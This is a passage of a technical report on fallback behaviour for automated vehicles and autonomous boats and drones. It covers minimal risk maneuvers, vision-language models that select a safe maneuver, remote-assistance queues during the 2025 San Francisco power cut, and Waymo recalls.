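If the missing model outputs the trajectory and the automated driving system cannot drive without it, EU rules require a minimal risk maneuver to the safest possible place. If a failure affects braking or steering, the rules also require the maneuver to account for the performance that remains. The evidence for following the last path comes from Huang and colleagues' tests of a slow van, so it does not justify doing the same on a motorway.

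### An unreadable sign in a city street

A car driving at 50 km/h detects a muddy temporary sign 60 meters ahead. Six of the planner's ten sampled readings are "road closed" and four are "closed to trucks". Lidar shows an empty street.

At constant speed, the car would have 1.5 seconds to decide whether to stop at the sign, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 3 m/s². A model that needs 1.33 seconds per answer, as in UNCAP, could read the sign once more in that time. If the car instead slows gently, at 2 m/s², it reaches 20 km/h after 4.2 seconds, about 20 meters before the sign. It can then wait until it is 8 meters away before deciding to stop. This gives it 6.3 seconds in total, enough for four readings. The sign also appears three times as wide in the image at 20 meters as it did at 60.

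If the sign is still unreadable, the car can turn into a side street, which is allowed under both readings. If there is no side street, it can pull in before the sign and wait. This stop is temporary, so the car may drive on by itself once it has resolved the doubt. An MRM would be worse here, because under ISO's standard the ADS cannot automatically return to normal after starting one. But if the maker has excluded roads with faulty signs from the ODD, the same roadside stop would be the end state of an MRM, since Kröger and Brettin list incorrect signaling among the ODD limits that lead to one.

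### A motorway lane wrongly reported clear

Suppose a car is driving at 120 km/h in the lane beside the hard shoulder. Its vision-language model (VLM) classifies the lane as clear with 97% confidence, but a barrier blocks it. Lidar detects the barrier at 180 meters, and the overlap check rejects the planned path. Half a second later, the car starts braking at 4 m/s².

| Time | Speed | Distance to barrier | Action |
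|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 km/h | 180 m | The check rejects the path |
| 0.5 s | 120 km/h | 163 m | Braking in the lane begins |
| 3.5 s | 77 km/h | 81 m | The car begins to move to the shoulder |
| 7.2 s | 23 km/h | 30 m | The car is on the shoulder |
| 8.8 s | 0 km/h | 24 m | Standstill |

The three seconds of braking before the car moves sideways follow UN Regulation 157, which normally bars a lane change in the first three seconds of an MRM. UNECE allows exceptions, for example if the shoulder is about to end. Under the regulation, the extra sideways acceleration should also stay at or below 1 m/s², so moving 3.5 meters sideways takes at least 3.7 seconds.

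The car brakes in its lane first because that is right whichever maneuver follows. After 3.5 seconds, the conventional planner might find a gap in the neighboring lane, where traffic may already have slowed for the roadworks. The car could then merge without stopping, provided the planner ignores the VLM's reports about lanes from then on. If there is no gap and the shoulder is occupied, the car stays in its lane and stops at the same distance from the barrier.

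This gentle sequence depends on early detection. If lidar first detects the barrier at 100 meters, the car must brake at 6.7 m/s², which collision avoidance should handle. Choosing a stopping place then has to wait until the car has avoided the crash.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends a controlled stop in the vehicle's path when several redundant sensors report conflicting information. A single disagreement between a VLM and lidar is a much smaller problem, because it casts doubt on the VLM while the sensors that the conventional planner needs may all agree.

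### A lost cloud link in a tunnel

A car enters a two-kilometer tunnel at 80 km/h and loses its link to a cloud model. At the heartbeat rate assumed earlier, the car detects the loss within about 9 meters.

If the cloud model only advises, the car should keep driving. It will be out of the tunnel in 90 seconds, and stopping would leave it in a live lane with little room for others to get around it. Until then, it can leave a larger gap to the car in front and postpone any optional lane change. Kröger and Brettin list even brief radio interruptions and dead spots as reasons for an MRM, but that makes sense only for a vehicle that needs the link to drive.

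Suppose the car does need the cloud model because it outputs the trajectory. At 80 km/h, a fresh plan covering 6.4 seconds would extend 142 meters. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 62 meters, so the car can wait 3.6 seconds for the link to return before braking and still stop within the planned path. If it also has a simple onboard lane-following function, and the map shows a lay-by 600 meters ahead, it can slow to 40 km/h and reach the lay-by in about 54 seconds. Driving at half the speed of other traffic is also hazardous, but probably less so than standing still in the lane.

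The tunnel may also cut off satellite positioning, so the car would have to locate the lay-by from distance traveled, markings or roadside equipment. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) proposes that roadside transmitters send vehicles the locations of safe stopping places for an MRM. It also proposes spreading out where vehicles hand control back to their drivers, because many handovers and MRMs in one area increase the danger. A cloud outage could cause the same problem if every car that depends on the service tries to use one lay-by.

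### When one score is too little

A single uncertainty score can help the car decide whether to slow down, and perhaps by how much, but not which of the maneuvers in these examples to choose. An entropy of 0.90 might come from two possible readings of a sign or two possible lane positions. The car can check a sign again while steering normally, but if the lane position is uncertain, steering toward the shoulder could put the car into a barrier. A score is even less useful for the motorway error, because the VLM was confident.

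The software that selects the maneuver needs the separate results: how much the planner's readings differ, how far its trajectories spread in meters, which check failed and where, and how old the latest answer is. It also needs facts unrelated to the planner, such as the distance to the vehicle behind, the condition of the brakes and whether there is a shoulder. It can then discard every maneuver whose requirements the car cannot meet and compare the expected consequences of the rest.

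If two causes occur together, the car should rely only on what neither has affected. If the car had lost only its link in the tunnel, it could still use the map, but without satellite positioning it may not know where it is on the map.

One score is enough for a vehicle with only one fallback, such as a slow shuttle that always stops in its lane. Engineers still have to show that this maneuver is acceptable everywhere the shuttle drives.

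### Changing maneuver midway

The right maneuver can become the wrong one partway through if the shoulder ends, a truck is blocking it, or a backup battery runs low. ISO's standard has a clause on changing from one type of minimal risk maneuver (MRM) to another, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium wants vehicles to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback. The group acknowledged in 2019 that there were no agreed criteria for when a vehicle should give up on parking and stop in its path instead.

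A time budget is one possible criterion. Suppose a car in slow traffic at 30 km/h has 60 seconds of backup power and is trying to reach the shoulder. Braking to a stop at 3 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds, so with a five-second reserve, the car has to give up on the shoulder after 52 seconds and stop in its lane, even if the next gap is close.

A lane change is harder to abandon because the car may be between lanes. UN Regulation 157 allows the car to steer back into its starting lane if traffic permits, and requires it to end the maneuver in a single lane. Once the car is more than halfway across, finishing is usually quicker than returning, so it should return only if something has entered the space it was moving into.

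It is also reasonable for a car to change to a better stopping place, for example if it has begun to stop in its lane and then finds the shoulder free. The benefit shrinks as the car slows, because following drivers have begun to react to a stopping vehicle. Kröger and Brettin warn that a car can confuse nearby drivers if it moves again after they have come to expect it to stay put.

Frequent changes are themselves dangerous. Brettin and colleagues describe a system that counts as outside its ODD when latency exceeds 250 milliseconds, so it may switch repeatedly if latency hovers around that figure. Similarly, a risk estimate that wavers around the 4.5% limit in the cost example would make the car repeatedly start and abandon the move to the shoulder.

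Separate entry and exit thresholds help here, as they do for the trigger. If engineers require an advantage of 1,000 units before any change, the car starts toward the shoulder only when the risk is below 3.5% and abandons the move only when the risk exceeds 5.5%. Engineers can also limit the number of attempts, so that after one abandoned lane change the car stops in its lane unless staying there becomes clearly more dangerous. An imminent collision should override both rules.

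ISO prevents another kind of switching by barring an automatic return from an MRM to normal driving. Slowing down or handing over to a conventional planner is easier to reverse, so it makes sense to try these first when there is time. But the restriction on MRMs gives makers an incentive to label a doubtful stop "temporary". A car that stops in a motorway lane to recheck a sign endangers the traffic behind it whatever the stop is called, so designers should allow temporary stops only where the car could acceptably remain.

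## Letting a vision-language model choose the fallback

A car has to recognize places where it could acceptably remain if it is to stop only there. A fixed rule can rank the hard shoulder above the traffic lane, but a car following that rule could still stop on a free stretch of shoulder next to a leaking fuel tanker. Some researchers therefore use a vision-language model (VLM) to select the safe action after another component detects a problem. One such system runs on a small boat, which moves slowly enough to wait several seconds for an answer.

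### A maritime code with a predefined fallback

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues designed the boat's system, Semantic Lookout, to fit the draft of an international code for autonomous ships (*Foundation models on the bridge*, 2025). Under that draft, a ship that leaves its operating limits should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. The operator must be able to override the navigation system at any time, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval. The ship therefore needs a safe, short maneuver for the time between the alarm and the operator's takeover. Experiments cited in the paper suggest that taking over an inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios.

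The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July on a voluntary basis. The IMO expects a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

IMO's adopted *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of a single system from the "operational envelope" of the whole ship. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue operating. A car whose advisory VLM stops responding is in a similar position. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state, and the actions for entering and leaving that state should be "predefined and able to be tested".

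It is debatable whether a VLM's choice can meet that condition. Engineers can define the available maneuvers in advance, but they can't specify which one the model will pick in a scene nobody foresaw. Christensen and colleagues rely on the approved set of maneuvers to satisfy the code. This is reasonable if every maneuver in the set would be tolerable whenever the model might choose it. Otherwise, an authority would also need evidence about the model's choices.

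### One choice from up to 15 paths

When an alarm comes, Semantic Lookout takes a single picture from the boat's forward camera, and a separate network marks which pixels show water. The software projects straight paths from the bow onto the picture and discards any that come within 40 pixels of something that isn't water. It keeps up to 15 of the rest, spread across the view, and numbers them. Option 0 is to hold position with the boat's thrusters.

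The VLM receives the numbered picture and a prompt with an instruction to prefer option 0 if uncertain. It returns a short description of the hazard, its implications, a general action, the number of one option and a confidence figure. Only the option number affects the boat's motion, so a choice with 30% confidence has the same effect as one with 95%. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot (about half a meter per second), without replanning, until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

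The boat holds position and notifies the operator if the model times out, if it returns an error or invalid output, or if no path passes the water check. In the picture tests, the researchers ran the model three times per scene and counted the result as holding position unless at least two answers agreed. On the boat, the software queries the model only once.

These defaults cover failures that ordinary software can recognize. They do not block a correctly formatted answer that sends the boat over a diver, because the water above a diver passes the check. The default is also easier to justify in a sheltered harbor than on a road, since a motorway lane was the worst place to stop in the earlier cost example.

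### Results in 40 harbor scenes

Christensen and colleagues tested 21 models and settings from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 40 harbor pictures. Ten showed a flag that warns of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". The researchers added the fires and signs to real pictures with an AI image editor. At least 11 people rated the options for each picture, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it.

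The table shows five of the models and two fixed rules. The description score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's text identified the hazard, explained why it mattered and proposed a general response.

| Selector | Acceptable choices | 95% interval | Description score | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 68% | 52–80% | 0.85 | 17.2 s |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 60% | 45–74% | 0.83 | 7.1 s |
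| GPT-5, high effort | 55% | 40–69% | 0.87 | 59.2 s |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 40–69% | 0.75 | 7.6 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 31–60% | 0.83 | 5.7 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 35–65% | None | None |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31–60% | None | None |

The best selector also chose one of the raters' preferred options in 48% of scenes, compared with 38% for holding position and 13% for keeping to starboard. But its lead over keeping to starboard on acceptable choices came from only seven scenes, and the intervals overlap widely. Some of that lead may also be luck, because it was the best of 21 candidates tested on the same pictures. Fifteen of the 21 did no better than always keeping to starboard.

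The prompt's wording also affected the choices. When the researchers removed the advice to prefer holding position, GPT-5 at minimal effort made an acceptable choice 68% of the time, up from 60%, but the preferred choice only 36% of the time, down from 40%.

All three companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The comparison with simple rules is still useful, because a new selector would have to beat the same rules.

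Counting acceptable choices also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Holding position was unacceptable in 22 scenes, while the best selector made an unacceptable choice in 13. If the selector's mistakes are on average more than about 1.7 times (22 divided by 13) as harmful as those from holding position, then holding position is the better policy. That is plausible in some settings, since a wrong path can carry a boat toward a hazard it would otherwise have avoided.

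Christensen and colleagues simulated the boat's motion in the fire scenes and measured how its distance from the fire changed. After 10 seconds, the best selector had brought the boat 0.3 meters closer on average. After 60 seconds, it had moved the boat 3.5 meters further away on average, with individual scenes ranging from 0.9 meters closer to 19.5 meters further away. Keeping course brought the boat 4.3 meters closer on average and keeping to starboard 2.9 meters closer, while holding position left the distance unchanged. The selector rarely moved the boat much closer to the fire, but a few scenes account for most of the average gain. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed in one place and did not include the model's 17-second delay.

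### Describing a hazard and choosing a path

GPT-4.1 described the hazards almost as well as the best models, but it chose acceptable and preferred options exactly as often as a policy of always holding position would. This suggests that it chose to hold position in most scenes. GPT-5 at high effort wrote the best descriptions but chose acceptable options less often than GPT-5 at low effort.

A description like "keep well clear of the divers" can be correct without identifying which of 15 lines on a picture keeps clear of them. The model has to connect the words to positions in the image, and small errors there change the answer. A good written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a selector has chosen a good maneuver. (The description scores are themselves uncertain, because GPT-5 graded them, including its own, though it was not told which model had written each one.)

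Some hazards were also much harder than others. GPT-5 at low effort had a description score of 0.97 for fires and 0.98 for signs, but only 0.51 for diver's flags. No model exceeded 0.62 on the flags, which are small and easy to confuse with ordinary buoys. Models that missed the hazard sometimes still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator reading the advice would not know that the model had missed the divers.

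### Five runs on the water

Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on a real boat, with a diver's flag on a buoy. A person raised each alert by hand. GPT-5, this time at medium effort, took about 30 seconds to answer. In one run, it identified the flag and chose a path to the left of the buoy. The operator then took over with a joystick and steered to a dock. All five operators docked safely, though three had never driven a boat.

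The runs show that the equipment works together, but not that the boat would have detected the flag by itself. The operators came to the controls only after the boat had begun its maneuver. Several were unsure whether the system was steering or making a suggestion, and they found its text too long to read at that moment. A car at 50 km/h would have traveled more than 400 meters before receiving the same answer.

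### Preparing the choice in advance

A selector can respond faster if it does the slow work before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system for robots and drones based on this idea.

During normal operation, FORTRESS prepares a list of fallback destinations. Engineers write general descriptions, such as "vacant road shoulders" or "empty flat roofs", and a VLM marks matching points in the camera image. The software stores their positions for later. Each VLM query takes 5.8 seconds on average.

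FORTRESS also prepares a list of dangers to avoid. A language model proposes short phrases like "Near Human" or "High Temperature", and a smaller model converts them into embeddings, as AESOP does with scene descriptions. The distance *d*(*x*, *φ*) between a place *x* and a danger *φ* is 1 minus the fraction in AESOP's anomaly score, so it is small when the objects detected near the place resemble the danger.

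The method classifies a place as unsafe if *d* is below a threshold Δ for any danger. Engineers set each threshold so that no more than a chosen share of known safe descriptions fall below it, which requires no examples of accidents. The method can also detect dangerous combinations, such as a person on a ladder, even if a person and a ladder would each be safe separately. But the thresholds don't limit missed dangers, and because each one limits false alarms for only one danger, the false alarms from ten dangers can add up.

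When the alarm comes, a conventional planner looks for a path *τ* to one of the stored places. It chooses the path whose most dangerous point is the least dangerous:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\;\max_{x \in \tau}\;\max_{\varphi}\;\bigl(\Delta_\varphi - d(x,\varphi)\bigr)$$

The planner treats physical obstacles as a further danger. If the safety check for a place gives a result above zero, no path there is safe, and the planner tries another place. On a small drone computer, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds. A car at 120 km/h would travel 43 meters in those 1.28 seconds.

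Ganai and colleagues compared this with asking a language model at the critical moment whether each scene was safe. They used synthetic descriptions of road scenes and data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The table gives results for three embedding models and three language models.

| Method | Dangerous road scenes detected | Safe road scenes flagged | Balanced accuracy, road | Balanced accuracy, robot |
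|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 81% | 2% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 65% | 10% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 83% | 2% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 100% | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| Asking o3-mini | 73% | 7% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 88% | 15% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the highest balanced accuracy in both settings, but with a different embedding model each time. No single version beats o4-mini in both, so engineers would have to test embedding models on their own kind of scene. The case for FORTRESS is stronger on speed, because o4-mini took 2.7 seconds per description and a planner has to check many points on many possible paths.

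In a simulated city, a drone had to land on a roof while avoiding people, fire trucks and other hazards. FORTRESS produced a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. A version of AESOP that avoided collisions but ignored what the objects were planned routes into dangerous places. Another method stayed four meters away from every object and often found no route. Both had the same landing sites as FORTRESS, so FORTRESS did better because it judged which objects were dangerous.

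Preparation would be harder for a car than for a drone, which can hover while it plans. At 120 km/h, a car travels 194 meters during one query for stopping places, so it may pass a lay-by before the software has stored that location. The software would have to look far ahead or combine the VLM's results with a map. Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals, such as a gap in the neighboring lane, to future work.

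### Driving on when part of the picture is missing

In *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to avoid stopping at all. They argue that immediate stops disrupt traffic and that a human driver with a partly blocked view can often continue carefully. Their system, LLM-RCO, takes control of a car when part of its camera image is missing.

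A VLM first uses earlier frames to infer what may be in the missing area, such as a cyclist approaching at constant speed. A language-model planner then chooses either to move or to stop, observe and move later. It outputs a short sequence of actions, each with a condition. Before each action, ordinary software checks whether the missing areas have changed in number or moved too far, and whether they and nearby road users fill more than 5% of the image. If the condition no longer holds, the system plans again. Another language model sets general limits based on the weather, light and traffic.

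Hu and colleagues made 53,895 short clips in which traffic lights, signs, pedestrians or bicycles were hidden, and used them to train a small vision-language model to choose the fallback. Without this training, the models they tested often chose to stop even when moving was possible.

The driving tests used 36 simulated routes and two existing driving systems, TransFuser and InterFuser. The score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. With nothing hidden, TransFuser scored 13.2 and InterFuser 71.3. The figures below are from tests with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

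| Hidden objects | TransFuser alone | With LLM-RCO | InterFuser alone | With LLM-RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 4.9 | 11.0 | 27.4 | 30.7 |
| Stop signs | 2.2 | 2.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Pedestrians | 0.3 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Bicycles | 6.5 | 9.1 | 36.5 | 41.8 |

LLM-RCO usually improved the score, but the gains for InterFuser were smaller than the variation between runs. Even with LLM-RCO, InterFuser's score was less than a third of normal when pedestrians were hidden. The scoring did not count red-light violations when the lights were hidden or stop-sign violations when the signs were hidden.

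A more basic problem with the comparison is that the baseline kept driving with an incomplete image instead of slowing down and stopping. The results therefore support LLM-RCO over continuing as normal, but they do not show that it is safer than the stops it is meant to replace. The researchers also triggered LLM-RCO as soon as they hid an object, whereas a real car would first have to detect that something was missing. These results also did not count the models' computing time as driving time. In a second test with a 30-minute limit that included computing time, most scores still improved, but the car usually completed less than 60% of the route.

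### Why trust another language model?

If a car has just stopped relying on one VLM, a second VLM given the same scene may repeat the mistake, because the two models may have the same weaknesses, as a planner and its checker may.

None of these experiments tests that situation. The boat normally follows waypoints without a language model, and TransFuser and InterFuser don't contain one. The FORTRESS landing tests began after an unspecified alarm. In these designs, the language model adds knowledge that the normal system lacks. That is a good reason to use it, but a much weaker one for a car whose planner is already a vision-language-action model (VLA).

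Even Semantic Lookout is not fully independent, because its proposed automatic alerts rely on GPT-4o. Christensen and colleagues adapt a detector from AESOP, in which GPT-4o describes each picture in one sentence. In a small test, the detector detected all ten edited hazards and raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 normal pictures. But GPT-4o's description score for diver's flags was only 0.39. If its sentence leaves out the flag, the detector may not raise an alarm, and the selector never runs.

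Restricting the model to approved options partly answers the objection because it limits the damage from a bad choice. In the earlier cost example, stopping in the motorway lane when the shoulder was available would add 4,500 units, far less than the 100,000 for a collision. This protection works only if the check can measure what makes an option unsafe. A shoulder next to a burning truck may pass every geometric test and still be the worst choice.

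FORTRESS goes further by having the model do some of its work before the trip, when engineers can read the list of dangers, add missing ones and test the thresholds. They cannot inspect the stopping places the VLM finds during the trip, although the planner checks these against the list. The system can still fail if the object detector misses the fire.

LLM-RCO provides the clearest evidence for checking a model's output with ordinary rules. Hu and colleagues added its parts one at a time in a test with hidden bicycles. TransFuser's score rose from 5.0 to 15.3 with the two language-model parts, which infer hazards and plan, and to 26.5 with the rule-based check. InterFuser's score fell slightly with the language-model parts alone, from 31.3 to 30.9, then rose to 33.3 with the check. The check produced the largest single gain for both systems, even though it only decided whether an action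 could still go ahead.

Asking the same model three times is a much weaker safeguard, since all three replies can share an error. A different model with a different sensor would be more convincing. IMO's code recommends that protective measures consist mainly of independent layers, and a second VLM using the same camera would be hard to defend as an independent layer.

How much the objection matters also depends on what caused the alarm. If the car has lost its connection, it can't reach a selector in the cloud either. If lidar has detected a barrier, the car should brake without consulting a language model. If a gesture is ambiguous, another model may only guess again, so a maneuver that suits both readings is better. A VLM is most useful when the car already has to stop and needs to choose a suitable place from several free ones.

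There may not be enough time even for that. A car braking from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² stops in 4.6 seconds. In the harbor test, only Claude Sonnet 4 answered faster than that on average, and only by about a tenth of a second. Braking from 120 km/h takes 11 seconds. If the answer arrives after 7.1 seconds, the car is still moving at 43 km/h but will stop within another 24 meters, which leaves few choices. Preparing the answer in advance or using a much faster onboard model would help.

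If a car's planner is a VLM or VLA, a cautious design would let a fixed rule choose the maneuver and let a second model reject a stopping place or select another approved one. If the second model's answer were late or invalid, the car would follow the rule's choice. This limits the second model's influence, but a mistaken rejection could still send the car to a worse place, so the alternatives need the same checks as the rule's choice.

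As with any checker, engineers would also have to measure the second model's accuracy on the scenes where the first had trouble, because it could do poorly there and still have a good average.

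## Blocked roads, remote help and restarting after a stop

A stopped car takes up part of the road until it drives off or somebody moves it. The harm from stopping, *F* in the earlier threshold, depends on how long the car stays there and who needs the road in the meantime.

*When Stopping Fails* collects 11 public reports of driverless vehicles that got in people's way or ignored their instructions. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered the robotaxi away by hand.

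The Austin car near the shooting hit nothing, so its stop was safe by the usual measure. According to the paper, a minimal risk condition (MRC) lowers the car's risk of a crash but does not ensure that other people can get past. It also creates work for police officers and paramedics who have more urgent things to do.

The cases show that stopping can cause serious harm, but not how often it does. Five of the 11 come from a single legislative hearing, one involves a delivery robot, and some concern vehicles that drove on when they should have stopped. The researchers describe the collection as a small sample and say that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently. The cases also don't show what would have happened if the vehicles that stopped had kept going.

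### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that they could cross, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) describes a failure of remote help in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi rides. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above usual and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

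Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or almost two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Waymo says the total includes stops in ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, since there weren't that many cars.

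Waymo told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA reports at least three, in which Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Both descriptions can be true, because one badly placed car can hold up an ambulance.

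Most of the cars' decisions at dark signals were sound. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day, and that the company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an operational management failure (Fortune, 2025). Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view.

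### One event, hundreds of questions

Companies can staff a remote assistance center for an average day because cars usually run into trouble at different times. If a fleet makes 400 unrelated requests an hour on average, it will rarely make more than about 460. But a power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to request help within the same hour. The cars also run the same software, so a scene that makes one unsure is likely to make the others unsure too.

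Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators and each request takes an operator 1.5 minutes. Together, the operators can handle 800 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car drives for two hours between requests, so the fleet makes about 400 requests an hour and the operators are idle half the time. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving.

Let *N* be the number of cars, *m* the minutes per request, *s* the number of operators and *T* the minutes a car drives between requests. Once the queue has settled, the average time a car stands still for each request is

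$$W \approx \frac{Nm}{s} - T$$

The formula applies when the result is longer than *m*; otherwise no lasting queue forms. Here *W* is 60 − 20, or 40 minutes, and about 533 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. The queue builds quickly, reaching about 210 cars after ten minutes and 410 after half an hour.

| Change | Time standing still per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
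| None | 40 min | 533 |
| Twice as many operators | 10 min | 267 |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 10 min | 267 |
| Half the fleet parks out of the way | 10 min | 133 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | No lasting queue | About 15 |

Reducing the number of requests works best in this example, and Waymo has since tried to do so. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and should lead to fewer requests. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals rise suddenly.

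Hiring more operators would help too, but outsiders can't easily judge how many a fleet needs. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. *When Stopping Fails* mentions a team of 70 on duty at any time, without naming the company. Seventy operators would prevent a queue in the example, but only if they covered no other cities.

Adding remote operators doesn't help if the cars cannot reach them. The San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car therefore needs a default action for when an operator doesn't answer, just as it does for when the model responds late. It could pull over before asking for help, or wait a set time and then cross the junction as a four-way stop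 if its own sensors show the way is clear.

The second default brings back some of the risk that the confirmation was meant to remove. But a cost threshold calculated for one car underestimates *F* when hundreds have already stopped, because each further stop blocks a detour that other traffic needs.

### What remote workers can and cannot do

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's "fleet response" agents provide remote assistance by answering questions from the car. In the same article, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote operation.

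Even a free operator with a good connection may answer too late. If a car asks whether a gap in traffic is long enough for a left turn, "go" may be right when the operator looks at the picture and wrong by the time the car acts. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for this problem, which sends the operator an overhead view of the scene with a short question and a few possible answers. The software predicts where other road users will be after the expected network and operator delay, *τ*, and colors the places where a collision would be likely at that time.

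Let *E* be the area the car would occupy after taking action *a*, and *O* the area occupied by others. For a question sent at time *t*, the action counts as safe if

$$P\bigl(E_{t+\tau}(a)\cap O_{t+\tau}=\varnothing\bigr) > 1-\lambda$$

The left side is the probability that the two areas do not overlap when the car acts, and *λ* is the collision probability the designers will tolerate. Before following an answer, the car's planner checks it again and rejects it if it is out of date, such as a waypoint the car has already passed, or if the car physically cannot follow it.

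Xie and colleagues tested LAVQA in a simulator with another vehicle on a conflicting path, and compared it with an operator who assumed the car would act immediately. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Maneuver | 0.2 s delay, ignored | 0.2 s delay, LAVQA | 0.4 s delay, ignored | 0.4 s delay, LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 100% | 16% | 100% | 66% |
| Turning right | 81% | 9% | 97% | 73% |
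| Turning left | 46% | 12% | 54% | 37% |

The operators were also simulated. They held the car back whenever they perceived a collision probability above 30%, a very lenient limit for a real road. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, even LAVQA led to a collision in more than a third of runs, and a person needs longer than that just to read the question.

The results support accounting for delay, but they more strongly support not asking operators about gaps in traffic at all. An operator can usefully tell a car that a traffic signal isn't working or a lane is closed, because that will still be true ten seconds later. The car itself should then choose when to move.

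### Help from people beside the car

A police officer standing next to a stalled car can see the whole scene and has no network delay. But the officer may have to call the company first, and San Francisco officials complained that in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond. *When Stopping Fails* therefore proposes cars that can follow gestures and spoken instructions from people on the spot, with remote assistance as additional help. It also suggests giving cars the machine-readable roadwork notices that some US road authorities publish.

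In controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, one gesture-recognition system covered in the paper recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer could make it less reliable, and research cited in the paper finds that vision-language models (VLMs) have trouble interpreting pedestrians' moving gestures.

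The researchers want the car to estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to make it. Hogan raises the same concern in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asking what a car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. The car could require more confidence before following riskier instructions. Stopping on a quiet street at a stranger's signal usually does little harm, but crossing against a red light could kill someone.

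After recognizing a gesture to wait, a car should treat the instruction as valid until it sees a clear signal to go, even if the person directing traffic is temporarily hidden. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their response to people directing traffic at junctions. The recall followed a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November.

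### Cars that moved when they should have waited

Complaints about blocked roads give companies a reason to make their cars clear the road sooner, but a car that moves too soon can also cause harm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software in some cars then wrongly classified them as being in the way.

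The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It changed the software so that waiting for a school bus took priority, but the change may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into further cases, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

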